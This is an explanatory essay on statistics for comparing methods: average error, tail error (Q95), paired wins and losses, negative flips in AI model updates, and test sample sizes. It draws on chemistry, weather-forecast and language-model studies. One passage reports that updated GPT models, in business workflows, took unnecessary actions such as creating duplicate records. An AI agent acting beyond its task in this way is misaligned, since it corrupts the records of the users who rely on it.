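The formula fails if the normal distribution is not centred on zero. Pernot and Savin (2021), in *Using the Gini coefficient to characterize the shape of computational chemistry error*, give an example of two normal distributions that both have an MAE of 1.0. The first has a Q95 of 2.46, as the formula predicts. The second has a Q95 of 1.16, because nearly all of its errors are close to 1. A user who looked only at the tolerance share at 1.0 would choose the first method, which is riskier, because 42% of its errors exceed 1.0, compared with 50% for the second.

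Real error distributions often aren't normal. Pernot and Savin estimated Q95 for nine functionals from the MAE and the mean signed error, assuming that the errors followed an off-centre normal distribution. The estimates were clearly too low for every functional except B97-1, for which the data were inconclusive.

### SLATM-L2 against MP2

Comparing the machine learning method SLATM-L2 with the physics-based method MP2 shows how far the average error and the risk of large errors can diverge. SLATM-L2 predicts a molecule's energy from its similarity to molecules with known energies. Zaspel and colleagues trained it on 1,000 molecules chosen at random from a set of 7,211, leaving 6,211 for testing. The reference values come from CCSD(T), a more accurate calculation that takes more computing time.

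The table compares the results that Pernot and colleagues reported with those that a centred normal distribution with the same MAE would give:

| | MP2 | SLATM-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (kcal/mol) | 1.31(1) | 1.26(3) |
| Errors within 1 kcal/mol, if normal | 46% | 47% |
| Errors within 1 kcal/mol, actual | 46% | 65% |
| Q95 (kcal/mol), if normal | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Q95 (kcal/mol), actual | 3.35(5) | 4.7(1) |

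MP2's errors are close to normally distributed, so its MAE gives a good idea of the rest of the distribution. SLATM-L2 has many more very small errors than its MAE suggests, and also many more large ones. It has more molecules than MP2 within any tolerance below about 3 kcal/mol, but fewer within larger tolerances. Even Hartree–Fock, with an MAE of 2.38 kcal/mol, is less likely than SLATM-L2 to miss by more than about 8 kcal/mol.

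Molecule by molecule, Pernot and Savin found that SLATM-L2 was closer on 61.3%, with a mean gain of −1.08 kcal/mol and a mean loss of 1.58 kcal/mol. Assuming no ties, the split is:

0.613 × (−1.08) + 0.387 × 1.58 = −0.05 kcal/mol

With wins and losses of these sizes, SLATM-L2 needed to win more than 59.4% of the molecules to have the lower MAE, and it won only slightly more than that. Its lead of 0.05 kcal/mol is small enough that it could be due to the choice of molecules. A user who counts wins would choose SLATM-L2, one who compares MAEs would have little reason to prefer either method, and one who fears large errors would choose MP2.

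Pernot and Savin proposed the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, as a warning of such tails. For absolute errors, it is the average difference between two randomly chosen errors, divided by twice the MAE. It is 0 if all the errors are equal, about 0.41 for a centred normal distribution, and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all of the error. Since a constant shift can hide a long tail, Pernot and Savin first subtract the most common error from every error. The coefficient is then 0.42 for MP2, 0.61 for SLATM-L2 and 0.66 for CAM-B3LYP, and they suggest inspecting any method above 0.5. The coefficient describes only the shape of the distribution, so it cannot replace Q95. The two normal distributions with an MAE of 1.0 both have a coefficient of 0.41 after this subtraction, although the Q95 of one is more than twice that of the other.

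### Retraining on the hard molecules

Unlike MP2, SLATM-L2 can learn from more examples. Pernot and colleagues added 350 molecules to its training set, all with errors too large to belong to the narrow central peak of its error distribution. For comparison, they trained another version with 350 randomly chosen molecules added instead.

| Training set | Test set | MAE (kcal/mol) | Q95 (kcal/mol) | Within 1 kcal/mol |
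|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | all 6,211 molecules | 1.26 | 4.7 | 65% |
| Original 1,000 | 5,861, without the 350 hard ones | 0.85 | 2.71 | 69% |
| 350 hard molecules added | the same 5,861 | 0.83 | 2.49 | 71% |
| 350 random molecules added | a different 5,861, including 328 hard ones | 0.95 | 3.15 | 74% |

At least nine tenths of the drop in both MAE and Q95 between the first and third rows comes from a change of test set. The MAE fell by a third and Q95 by almost half after the hard molecules were added to the training set, but those molecules were also removed from the test set, because a model can't be tested fairly on molecules it has trained on. The second row shows that the original model already had an MAE of 0.85 kcal/mol and a Q95 of 2.71 kcal/mol on the easier test set. Retraining lowered these only to 0.83 and 2.49 kcal/mol.

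The effect is this large because the 350 molecules make up less than 6% of the original test set but account for about 36% of the total error, with an average error of about 8 kcal/mol. Because they are also more than 5% of the set, removing them removes the errors that had determined Q95.

The version with random molecules added was tested on a much harder set, which still contained 328 of the 350 hard molecules. The original model's MAE on that set would have been about 1.26 kcal/mol, the same as on the full set, so the fall to 0.95 is mostly a real improvement. The published figures therefore do not show that hard molecules are better training examples than random ones, even though the MAE was lower with hard molecules added (0.83) than with random ones (0.95). A fair comparison would test both versions on the same molecules, including some hard ones that neither had trained on.

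### Scoring only the extreme cases

Choosing test items by how they turned out can also distort comparisons of weather forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares AI models with HRES, a physics-based model that forecasts record-breaking weather much more often than they do. Physics-based models usually score better on tests limited to cases where an extreme event occurred, which count missed events but not false alarms. AI models generally do better under scores that penalize false alarms more than misses. The study found that all the models contained similar information, and that the rankings differed largely because the models predicted extremes too often or too rarely.

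In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that give probabilities instead of a single forecast. The models clearly outperformed a leading physics-based system on extreme heat, including record-breaking heat, in every region studied. Wessel and colleagues argue that many reported weaknesses of AI models come from comparing single forecasts that aim at different quantities, such as the average outcome and one possible outcome.

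A user who fears large errors should therefore count them over all cases, unless false alarms do no harm. Q95 includes both kinds of error without distinguishing between them. If a missed heatwave is much worse than a false alarm, the user needs a separate limit for each direction of error.

### What Q95 leaves out

Q95 depends on a small part of the error distribution. It would not change if every error below it were halved or every error above it were multiplied by ten. In the comparison with MP2, Q95 therefore does not reflect SLATM-L2's many very small errors. This is reasonable if errors are harmless up to a sharp limit. But most chemists would also benefit from smaller everyday errors, so they have reason to look at the MAE as well. Pernot and Savin advise publishing both.

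The retraining test shows that Q95 can also fall while the most extreme errors grow. Adding the hard molecules to the training set lowered Q95 on the same 5,861 molecules from 2.71 to 2.49 kcal/mol and left the standard deviation of the errors at 1.20 kcal/mol. But the kurtosis, a measure that the most extreme errors dominate, rose from 4.8 to 8.1. Because the standard deviation did not change, the higher kurtosis means that the most extreme errors grew.

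Reporting several points in the tail helps. *MARA* (2026), which introduces an addition to machine learning models of the forces in molecules, reports Q95, Q99 (the error that only 1% of cases exceed) and the maximum error. The addition lowered Q95 and Q99 for every molecule tested, by 5% to 6% on average. It lowered the maximum error by 15% on average, but not for every molecule.

Estimating Q95 also takes more test items than estimating the MAE. On the 41 reactions, for example, the newer correction for weak attraction lowered the MAE of most functionals, but it clearly lowered Q95 for only three of the ten. The correction may not prevent large errors, or 41 reactions may be too few to show that it does.

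### Finding new large errors

Q95 describes each method separately, so it does not show whether two methods make their large errors on the same items. Suppose that on 100 items, methods A and B each have 90 errors of 1 and ten errors of 10. Both have an MAE of 1.9 and a Q95 of 10. If the large errors fall on the same ten items, switching from B to A changes nothing. If they fall on entirely different items, switching removes ten large errors and introduces ten new ones.

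The curve of paired differences distinguishes these cases. If the large errors coincide, the curve jumps from 0% to 100% at zero. If they don't, it reaches only 90% at zero and stays there until +9, because A's error is larger by 9 on ten of the items. In general, the right-hand tail gives the share of items on which switching to A increases the error by more than t:

share of losses larger than t = 1 − F(t)

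Most of SLATM-L2's large errors are probably new in this sense, because its errors are essentially uncorrelated with MP2's. SLATM-L2's absolute error exceeds 4.7 kcal/mol on about 310 molecules. If the two methods' absolute errors were independent, MP2's would exceed 3.35 kcal/mol on only about 15 of those. On the other 295 or so, switching from MP2 to SLATM-L2 would increase the error by at least 1.35 kcal/mol.

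A large loss does not always take an error past the user's tolerance, though. With a tolerance of 3 kcal/mol, an increase of 4 kcal/mol creates a new failure if it takes the error from 0 to 4, but not if it takes the error from 10 to 14. A user with a fixed tolerance can instead count the items on which only the new method's error exceeds it and the items on which only the old method's error does. The difference between the two counts, divided by N, is the change in the tolerance share.

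## Right-or-wrong scores and updates of AI models

Many tests of AI models mark each answer right or wrong, which amounts to an absolute error of 0 or 1. A numerical answer that is off by 1 then counts the same as one off by 1,000. When a developer replaces an old model with a new one, an item that only the new model gets right is a *positive flip*, and an item that only the old model got right is a *negative flip*. The models tie on all other items, because both are right or both are wrong.

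### Splitting a change in accuracy

With the new model as method A, the paired difference is −1 on every positive flip, +1 on every negative flip and 0 on every tie. The SIP is therefore the positive-flip share, the loss share is the negative-flip share, the mean gain is −1 and the mean loss is +1. The MAE is the share of wrong answers, so the split becomes:

error rate (new) − error rate (old) = positive-flip share × (−1) + negative-flip share × 1

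Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, so reversing the signs gives:

**change in accuracy = positive-flip share − negative-flip share**

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

With 12 positive flips and 8 negative flips, accuracy rises by 4 points, from 60% to 64%. The other 80 questions are ties, so the loss share is 8% while 1 − SIP is 88%.

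As in the oxytocin trial, the two success rates alone only limit the possible numbers of flips, which range from 4 positive and no negative to 40 positive and 36 negative. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, give a similar example, in which an update corrects 6% of the test cases and introduces errors on another 5%, for a gain of 1 point.

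With right-or-wrong scores, the rankings by average error and by wins always agree. Q95 adds almost no information, because it is 0 if at most 5% of the answers are wrong and 1 otherwise. Users can still disagree about an update, but only because some mind a new error more than they value a correction.

### Negative flips in image classifiers

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the *negative flip rate* for image classifiers, which is the share of test images that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of the classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the test images, but on 10.4% of the images one copy was right and the other wrong. Because the accuracies were equal, each copy was the wrong one on half of those images, so replacing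 one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the test images without changing the accuracy.

A better model also makes new errors. When Yan and colleagues replaced the small classifier ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, an improvement of 4.39 points. But 4.89% of the images went from right to wrong (the negative flip rate), which is more than the net improvement. The share that went from wrong to right (the positive flips) must therefore have been 4.39 + 4.89 = 9.28%.

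Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the number of all test items. Other divisors are also in use, and they give very different percentages for the same flips:

| Negative flips as a share of | 100-question example | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| all items | 8% | 4.9% |
| items the old model got right | 13% | 7.0% |
| items the new model gets wrong | 22% | 18.9% |
| negative flips expected if the two models' errors were independent | 37% | 27.1% |

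Cai and colleagues report the third of these percentages alongside the first because it shows how many of the new model's errors are new to users. Yan and colleagues added the last percentage to compare updates between models of different accuracy.

Recent work often divides the number of negative flips by the number of items that the old model got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, report a negative flip rate of 29.3% for an update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two open language models. The 365 negative flips are 29.3% of the 1,245 multiple-choice questions that the old model got right, but 12.2% of all 3,000 questions.

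This divisor suits users who want to know how many of their working cases will break. But the difference between the resulting rates no longer equals the change in accuracy. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) studied search programs that find relevant passages for a question-answering system. It replaced BM25, an older method based on matching words, with a neural network called BGE. On 648 financial questions, BM25 had found a relevant passage for 306. BGE fixed 184 of the 342 failures, or 54%, and broke 28 of the 306 successes, or 9%. These rates differ by 45 percentage points, but the share of questions with a relevant passage rose by only 24 points, from 47% to 71%. Dividing both counts by 648 instead gives 28.4% and 4.3%, which differ by 24 points.

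### Pass probabilities

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Its *pass probability* on an item is the chance that it answers correctly, which researchers estimate by asking many times. The model's error on that item is then 1 minus the pass probability, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. This brings back wins and losses of different sizes, as in this invented example:

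| Item | Old model's pass probability | New model's pass probability | Paired difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

The new model has an SIP of 0.6, a loss share of 0.2, a mean gain of −0.3 and a mean loss of 0.5. The split is:

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.08

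This corresponds to an 8-point rise in accuracy. With pass probabilities, a model can again win more items than it loses and still have the lower average. If the new model never answered item 4 correctly, it would still win three of the four untied items, but its average pass probability would be 0.58, lower than the old model's.

### Three migrations between GPT models

Xu and Wu estimated pass probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is the most powerful of the three versions of GPT-5.6, which became broadly available in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). They studied the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Their 900 items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 hard mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions.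 Each model attempted every item 50 times, which gave 135,000 responses in total. For each item, the requests to the three models differed only in the model's name, as they would for a customer who upgrades without changing any other code.

An item counts as reliably improved or reliably regressed if it meets two conditions. The difference between the two models' results must be statistically significant, and the share of correct answers must have moved by at least 20 percentage points. Items whose change was almost certainly smaller than 20 points count as practically equivalent, and the rest are inconclusive. These are the results for all nine comparisons:

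| Migration | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved | Regressed | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
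| 5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

Every row has both reliable improvements and reliable regressions, including the six in which accuracy rose. A customer who looked only at accuracy would have accepted all six, even though 4.4% to 8.3% of the items reliably regressed in each.

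The largest gain in accuracy was 7.3 points, on mathematics, where 17% of the problems improved and 6% regressed. These shares differ by 11 points rather than 7.3 for two reasons. With 100 problems, each improved problem adds a full percentage point to the share that improved, but it may add as little as 0.2 points to accuracy. The other 77 problems can also have changed by smaller amounts, which affect accuracy but not the two shares. Similarly, in the five-item example, ignoring statistical significance, items 2 and 3 improve by at least 20 points and item 4 regresses, so the shares are 40% and 20%, a difference of 20 points, while accuracy rises by only 8 points.

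The shares also depend on the 20-point threshold. At a threshold of 25 points, 15 of the mathematics problems improved and 3 regressed. Half of the six regressions were therefore between 20 and 25 points, which a customer might tolerate. Xu and Wu do not report a mean gain or a mean loss, but they released every response, so anyone can calculate both.

The share of problems that regress in an update also depends on which model the customer used before. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 45.7% for GPT-5.4, 53.0% for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for Sol. A customer who moved directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol would have seen 5% of the problems regress. One who had switched to GPT-5.5 first would have seen 15% regress on moving to Sol, partly because Sol lost some of GPT-5.5's improvements over GPT-5.4.

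These shares are probably higher than they would be on most tests. Xu and Wu chose the three tests from eleven candidates because the models passed many of the items on some attempts and failed them on others. On an easier test, where the models always got most items right, few items would have room to change. Some widely used tests are now like this. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 sampled questions had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models.

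### When the scoring rule creates the loss

The instruction-following test has official strict and loose scores. The strict score checks a response exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score repeats the check after removing certain formatting differences.

Accuracy fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring. Each model gave 15,000 responses to these prompts. The number that failed only because of their format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed for other reasons rose only from 4,528 to 4,534.

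Whether the move to Sol was a step backwards therefore depends on who or what reads the answers. A program that expects an exact format may stop working, while a person might not notice any difference.

The results for the search programs similarly depend on the scoring rule. Irankhah and Arif also tested them on 7,405 questions that require information from more than one passage. If finding one relevant passage counts as a success, BGE failed on 143 of the 6,484 questions where BM25 succeeded, or 2.2%. If the program must find all the relevant passages, BGE failed on 334 of 2,432, or 13.7%. The number of these failures only slightly more than doubled under the stricter rule, but the rate was six times as high, mostly because BM25 succeeded on far fewer questions.

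### Predicting which items will regress

Customers of commercial models often can't keep the old version. On 1 October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.1 the following April and recommended GPT-6 Sol as the replacement. Customers would like to know in advance which requests the new model will get wrong.

Sheng and Lu looked for signals that warn of negative flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, with settings that make each model give the same answer every time. Among the items that the old model got right, they used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated negative flips from items that stayed right. AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than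 a randomly chosen item that stayed right. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The old model's confidence might help predict negative flips, since a model that was nearly guessing could easily lose a correct answer. Low confidence identified negative flips fairly well on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, with values of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on the programming test HumanEval, with values of 0.44 to 0.64. Yan and colleagues had similarly found that images with negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many images that did not flip.

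The new model's confidence did better on MMLU-Pro, at 0.82 to 0.85, and was usually sufficient for simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions often helped, for instance by measuring how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. But the benefit varied between updates. On HumanEval, adding this comparison to the new model's confidence raised the AUROC by 0.22 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.11 for the Mistral update. These figures are imprecise because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on that test. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat using the best one alone.

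Prediction is harder still in actual use, because nobody knows which of the old model's answers would have been right. When Sheng and Lu included all items, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new model's confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong, and returning those to the old model doesn't correct them.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the most successful of three cases, the Gemma update on HumanEval, this repaired 5 of the 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two cases, using the comparison between versions to pick the requests repaired some negative flips but lost about as many positive ones, or slightly more. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose beforehand might do worse. The method requires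 the old model to stay available, and several signals depend on internal values that commercial providers do not reveal, so it offers little help to someone who must leave GPT-5.1.

Such a user may do better with groups of items than with single items. *CASPER* (2026) proposes running the updated model on a few representative tests from each group and using the results to decide which groups to test first. An update can affect groups quite differently. In Xu and Wu's data, accuracy on 57 medical questions fell by 3.2 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while accuracy on the whole knowledge test rose by 2.3 points. With so few questions, the drop could be due to chance, but it would give a medical user a reason to test more medical questions.

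The failures may also have a common cause. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with versions of GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows. In the workflows that went from reliably right to reliably wrong, two thirds of the failures involved either unnecessary actions, such as creating duplicate records, or writing a wrong value. A customer who knows this can add a check for duplicates without predicting which workflows will fail.

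### How much a new error should count

Someone choosing a model for the first time has little reason to treat negative flips separately. In the 100-question example, the new model gets 64 questions right and the old one 60. If all errors are equally harmful, the new model's errors on the 8 questions that only the old model got right are no worse for this user than its errors on the 28 that both models got wrong.

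Existing users, however, have adapted to the old model. They may already check the kinds of answer it often got wrong, so a correction helps them less. A new error is more harmful if it occurs in the kinds of answer the old model usually got right, because users may have stopped checking those.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with paid participants who had to decide whether objects were defective. An AI adviser made a recommendation for each object. Participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they declined the advice. The adviser was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. A participant who had learned the pattern could earn 3.2 cents per object on average.

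Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. This raised a participant's maximum expected earnings by only 0.2 cents per object, to 3.4 cents, while each unexpected error still cost 16 cents. Participants did worse than with no update when the update introduced new errors, and better when it only removed old ones. Bansal and colleagues had made mistakes expensive to imitate high-stakes decisions, and participants could relearn the pattern over time. The experiment therefore shows that a more accurate model can make its users' results worse for a while, but not that it usually does.

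A simple weight can express the difference between new and existing users. Suppose a user considers each new error w times as bad as each correction is good. The update is then worthwhile if:

positive-flip share > w × negative-flip share

For a new user, w is 1 and the rule is the same as comparing accuracies. In the 100-question example, the update is worthwhile if w is below 12 / 8 = 1.5. The limit is about 1.9 for the change from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, and about 6.6 for the change from BM25 to BGE on financial questions. An existing user could reasonably set w between 1.9 and 6.6, and would then reject the first two updates and accept the third.

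Developers can also train a new model to avoid negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to imitate ResNet-18's output, with extra weight on images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly. This lowered the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.90% but raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%, so the positive flip rate must have fallen from 9.28% to 6.82%. Losing about 2.5 points of corrections to avoid 2 points of new errors is worthwhile if w is above about 1.2.

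Reducing the number of broken questions can mean losing many more fixes. Irankhah and Arif merged the results of BM25 and BGE without increasing the number of passages. On 3,452 questions, this reduced broken questions from 97 to 23 but also reduced fixed ones from 1,274 to 896. A user would prefer the merged results only if they considered breaking a question more than five times as bad as fixing one is good.

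A low negative flip rate is not a sufficient goal, because a developer can reduce it to zero by keeping the old model, and it can also fall while accuracy gets worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating an image classifier to recognise 100 categories instead of 50. On the original 50, ordinary training gave a negative flip rate of 14.0% and an error rate of 40.4%. An earlier method lowered the negative flip rate to 12.1% but raised the error rate to 41.3%. One version of the paper's own method lowered the negative flip rate to 9.3% and the error rate to 34.3%, and it was also slightly more accurate over all 100 categories. An update can therefore avoid new errors without losing accuracy, which is better for both new and existing users.

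## How many test items the comparison needs

The 41 reactions or 471 solids in a test set are a sample of the cases a user might meet, and a different sample would give a somewhat different MAE difference and SIP. Miller likewise treats the questions in an AI test as random draws from a much larger, unseen set. The number of items a comparison needs depends on the size of this sampling variation relative to the difference the user wants to detect.

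### The uncertainty of a win share

If the items are independent draws and method A wins a share p of N items, the standard error of that share is:

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

For a share of 0.61 on 41 items, the standard error is 0.076, or about 0.08. Pernot and Savin published the same value, 0.61(8), for 41 reactions. They compared the functional PBE0 plus D4, a newer correction for weak attraction, against PBE0 plus the older D3. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from 0.46 to 0.76.

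Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. With about 76 reactions, the interval around 0.61 would just exclude 0.5. But if the true share were 0.61, about half of test sets that size would give a lower share, and their intervals would include 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 160 reactions.

The *sign test* checks whether one method wins more often than chance would explain. It leaves out ties and treats each remaining item as a coin toss. In the first table of invented band gaps, A won three items, lost one and tied one. Four coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 5%.

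The sign test leaves out ties, so it can disagree with a check of whether the interval for the SIP includes 0.5. If 10% of the items are ties, two evenly matched methods each win 45% of all items, not 50%.

### Redrawing whole items

No simple formula gives the uncertainty of the mean gain or the mean loss, but the bootstrap works for all the quantities in the split:

1. Draw N items at random from the N test items, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
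2. For each item drawn, take both methods' errors on that item.
3. Compute the MAE difference, SIP, mean gain and mean loss for this draw.
4. Repeat many times. Pernot and Savin used 1,000 draws.

The standard deviation of the results for each quantity is its standard uncertainty, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval. These are three possible draws from the five invented band gaps:

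| Items drawn | MAE difference (eV) | SIP | Mean gain (eV) | Mean loss (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (original) | −0.14 | 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.06 | 0.6 | −0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | −0.34 | 0.8 | −0.43 | undefined |
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | +0.06 | 0.4 | −0.35 | 0.50 |

The second draw has no mean loss because it does not include item 4, the only item A loses. This can also happen with real data. With the functional RPBE, D4 lost to D3 on only two of the 41 reactions, and about 13% of draws would include neither. The SIP there is fairly precise, at 0.95(3), but the mean loss is uncertain, at 2(1) kcal/mol.

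Drawing both errors together preserves the correlation between the methods. For PBE0, the MAEs are 2.3(3) kcal/mol with D4 and 2.6(4) with D3. If these were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 kcal/mol, and a difference of 0.3 would mean little. But a draw with many difficult reactions raises both MAEs. If r is the correlation between the two MAEs and u_A and u_B are their standard errors, then:

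standard error of the difference = √(u_A² + u_B² − 2 × r × u_A × u_B)

The errors themselves have a correlation of 0.98, which suggests an r of about 0.98², or 0.96. The standard error then falls to 0.14 kcal/mol, and the difference is just over two standard errors from zero.

### D4 against D3

Pernot and Savin found a significant difference in MAE between D4 and D3, while the interval for the SIP included 0.5. This can happen because D4's wins average 0.7 kcal/mol and its losses only 0.4. A user can be fairly confident that D4 lowers the average error of PBE0 on reactions like these, but less confident that it wins on more of them than it loses.

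The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though, because some of the reactions are ties. D3 has a mean SIP of 0.29 against the two variants of D4, which always tie with each other, meaning that D3 won 12 of the 41 reactions. D4 won 25, and the other four were ties. On the 37 untied reactions, the sign test gives a p-value of 4.7%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If the four ties had been losses for D4, the p-value would be 21%. Because the conclusion depends on four reactions, there is good reason to test more.

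The opposite happened with CAM-B3LYP and B97-1. CAM-B3LYP's share of wins is more than five standard errors above one half, but the difference in MAE is too uncertain to tell which method has the lower MAE.

### The chance that the order is wrong

In the last draw in the table above, the MAE difference is positive, although the original difference is negative. The share of draws in which the sign differs from the original is the *inversion probability*, which Pernot and Savin interpret as the chance that the true order of the methods is the reverse of the observed one. It is about half the p-value, so the usual 5% threshold corresponds to an inversion probability of 2.5%. If there is no evidence in the data that either method is better, the inversion probability is about 50%.

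The inversion probability, the chance that the method with the higher observed MAE really has the lower one, is 29% for CAM-B3LYP against B97-1 and 12% for PBE0 against B97-1. For Q95, the values for B97-1 and PBE0 are 2.7(4) and 3.3(5) kcal/mol. The p-value for their difference is 33% if the two values are treated as independent, but 2% if the molecules are resampled with both methods' errors on each molecule kept together.

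With more than two methods, the *ranking probability matrix* shows how secure each place in the ranking is. It has a row for each method and a column for each rank. In every draw, the analyst ranks all the methods on the same redrawn items. Each entry is the share of draws in which the method had that rank. For the nine functionals ranked by MAE, PBE's eighth place and BH&HLYP's ninth are secure, but the first three places are not.

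Pernot and Savin also computed these matrices for random subsets of the 471 band gaps. With only 100 solids, the first two places by MAE remained fairly stable, but the lower places became much less certain. Ranked by Q95, mBJ kept first place, but the order of the other methods became uncertain down to the last ranks. Adding methods also makes the ranking less certain, because more of them have nearly equal scores. The matrices may make the ranking look more certain than it is, since the standard bootstrap tends to understate how much ranks vary.

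### Thirty items, sixty items, or thousands

A bootstrap test can mislead when there are few items. Pernot and Savin simulated pairs of methods with identical error distributions and counted how often a test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference. Keeping this false alarm rate at or below 7.5% required at least 30 items for comparing MAEs and at least 60 for comparing Q95 values. With 30 items, the rate for Q95 reached about 12%, as one would expect when only one or two errors lie above Q95.

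The 41 reactions are therefore enough for a test of MAEs but not of Q95, and the 21 dielectric constants are too few for either. These minimums limit false alarms but don't ensure that the test will detect a real difference, which can take far more items.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for that number. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level:

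**N = (2.8 × s / Δ)²**

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The MAEs of the band gap methods mBJ and HSE06 differ by 0.03 eV. The published inversion probability implies that detecting a true difference of that size would take about 2,000 solids.

When answers are either right or wrong, s² is approximately the share of items that flip in either direction, since ties contribute nothing. The formula becomes:

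N ≈ 7.85 × share of flips / (difference in accuracy)²

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the new model had 12 positive and 8 negative flips. A sign test on those 20 questions gives a p-value of 0.50. Detecting a 4-point improvement when 20% of the questions flip would take about 980 questions. Detecting the same improvement takes fewer questions when the two models rarely disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes the number of flips as the effective sample size.

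Small tests therefore cannot detect small improvements. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that significance requires at least six flips, all in the same direction. Six coin tosses all land the same way 3% of the time, and five do so 6% of the time. On 60 tasks, six flips amount to 10 percentage points, so no smaller improvement could be significant. *PolyRoute* (2026) has 322 items and uses a stricter 1% level. Its top five systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect among them is also 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between any two of them, 2.8 points.

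Someone planning a test should also use a formula for paired data. Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores. Comparing them requires 1,028 questions. Several common calculators are designed for separate samples, and the natural shortcut of multiplying their output by 1 minus the correlation gives only 515.

### Related questions

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. But many AI tests contain clusters of related questions, such as several about the same passage. A model that misinterprets the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

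Miller measured the effect of clustering on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for clusters of questions about the same passage. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The nitrides that are crystal forms of the same compound raise the same problem.

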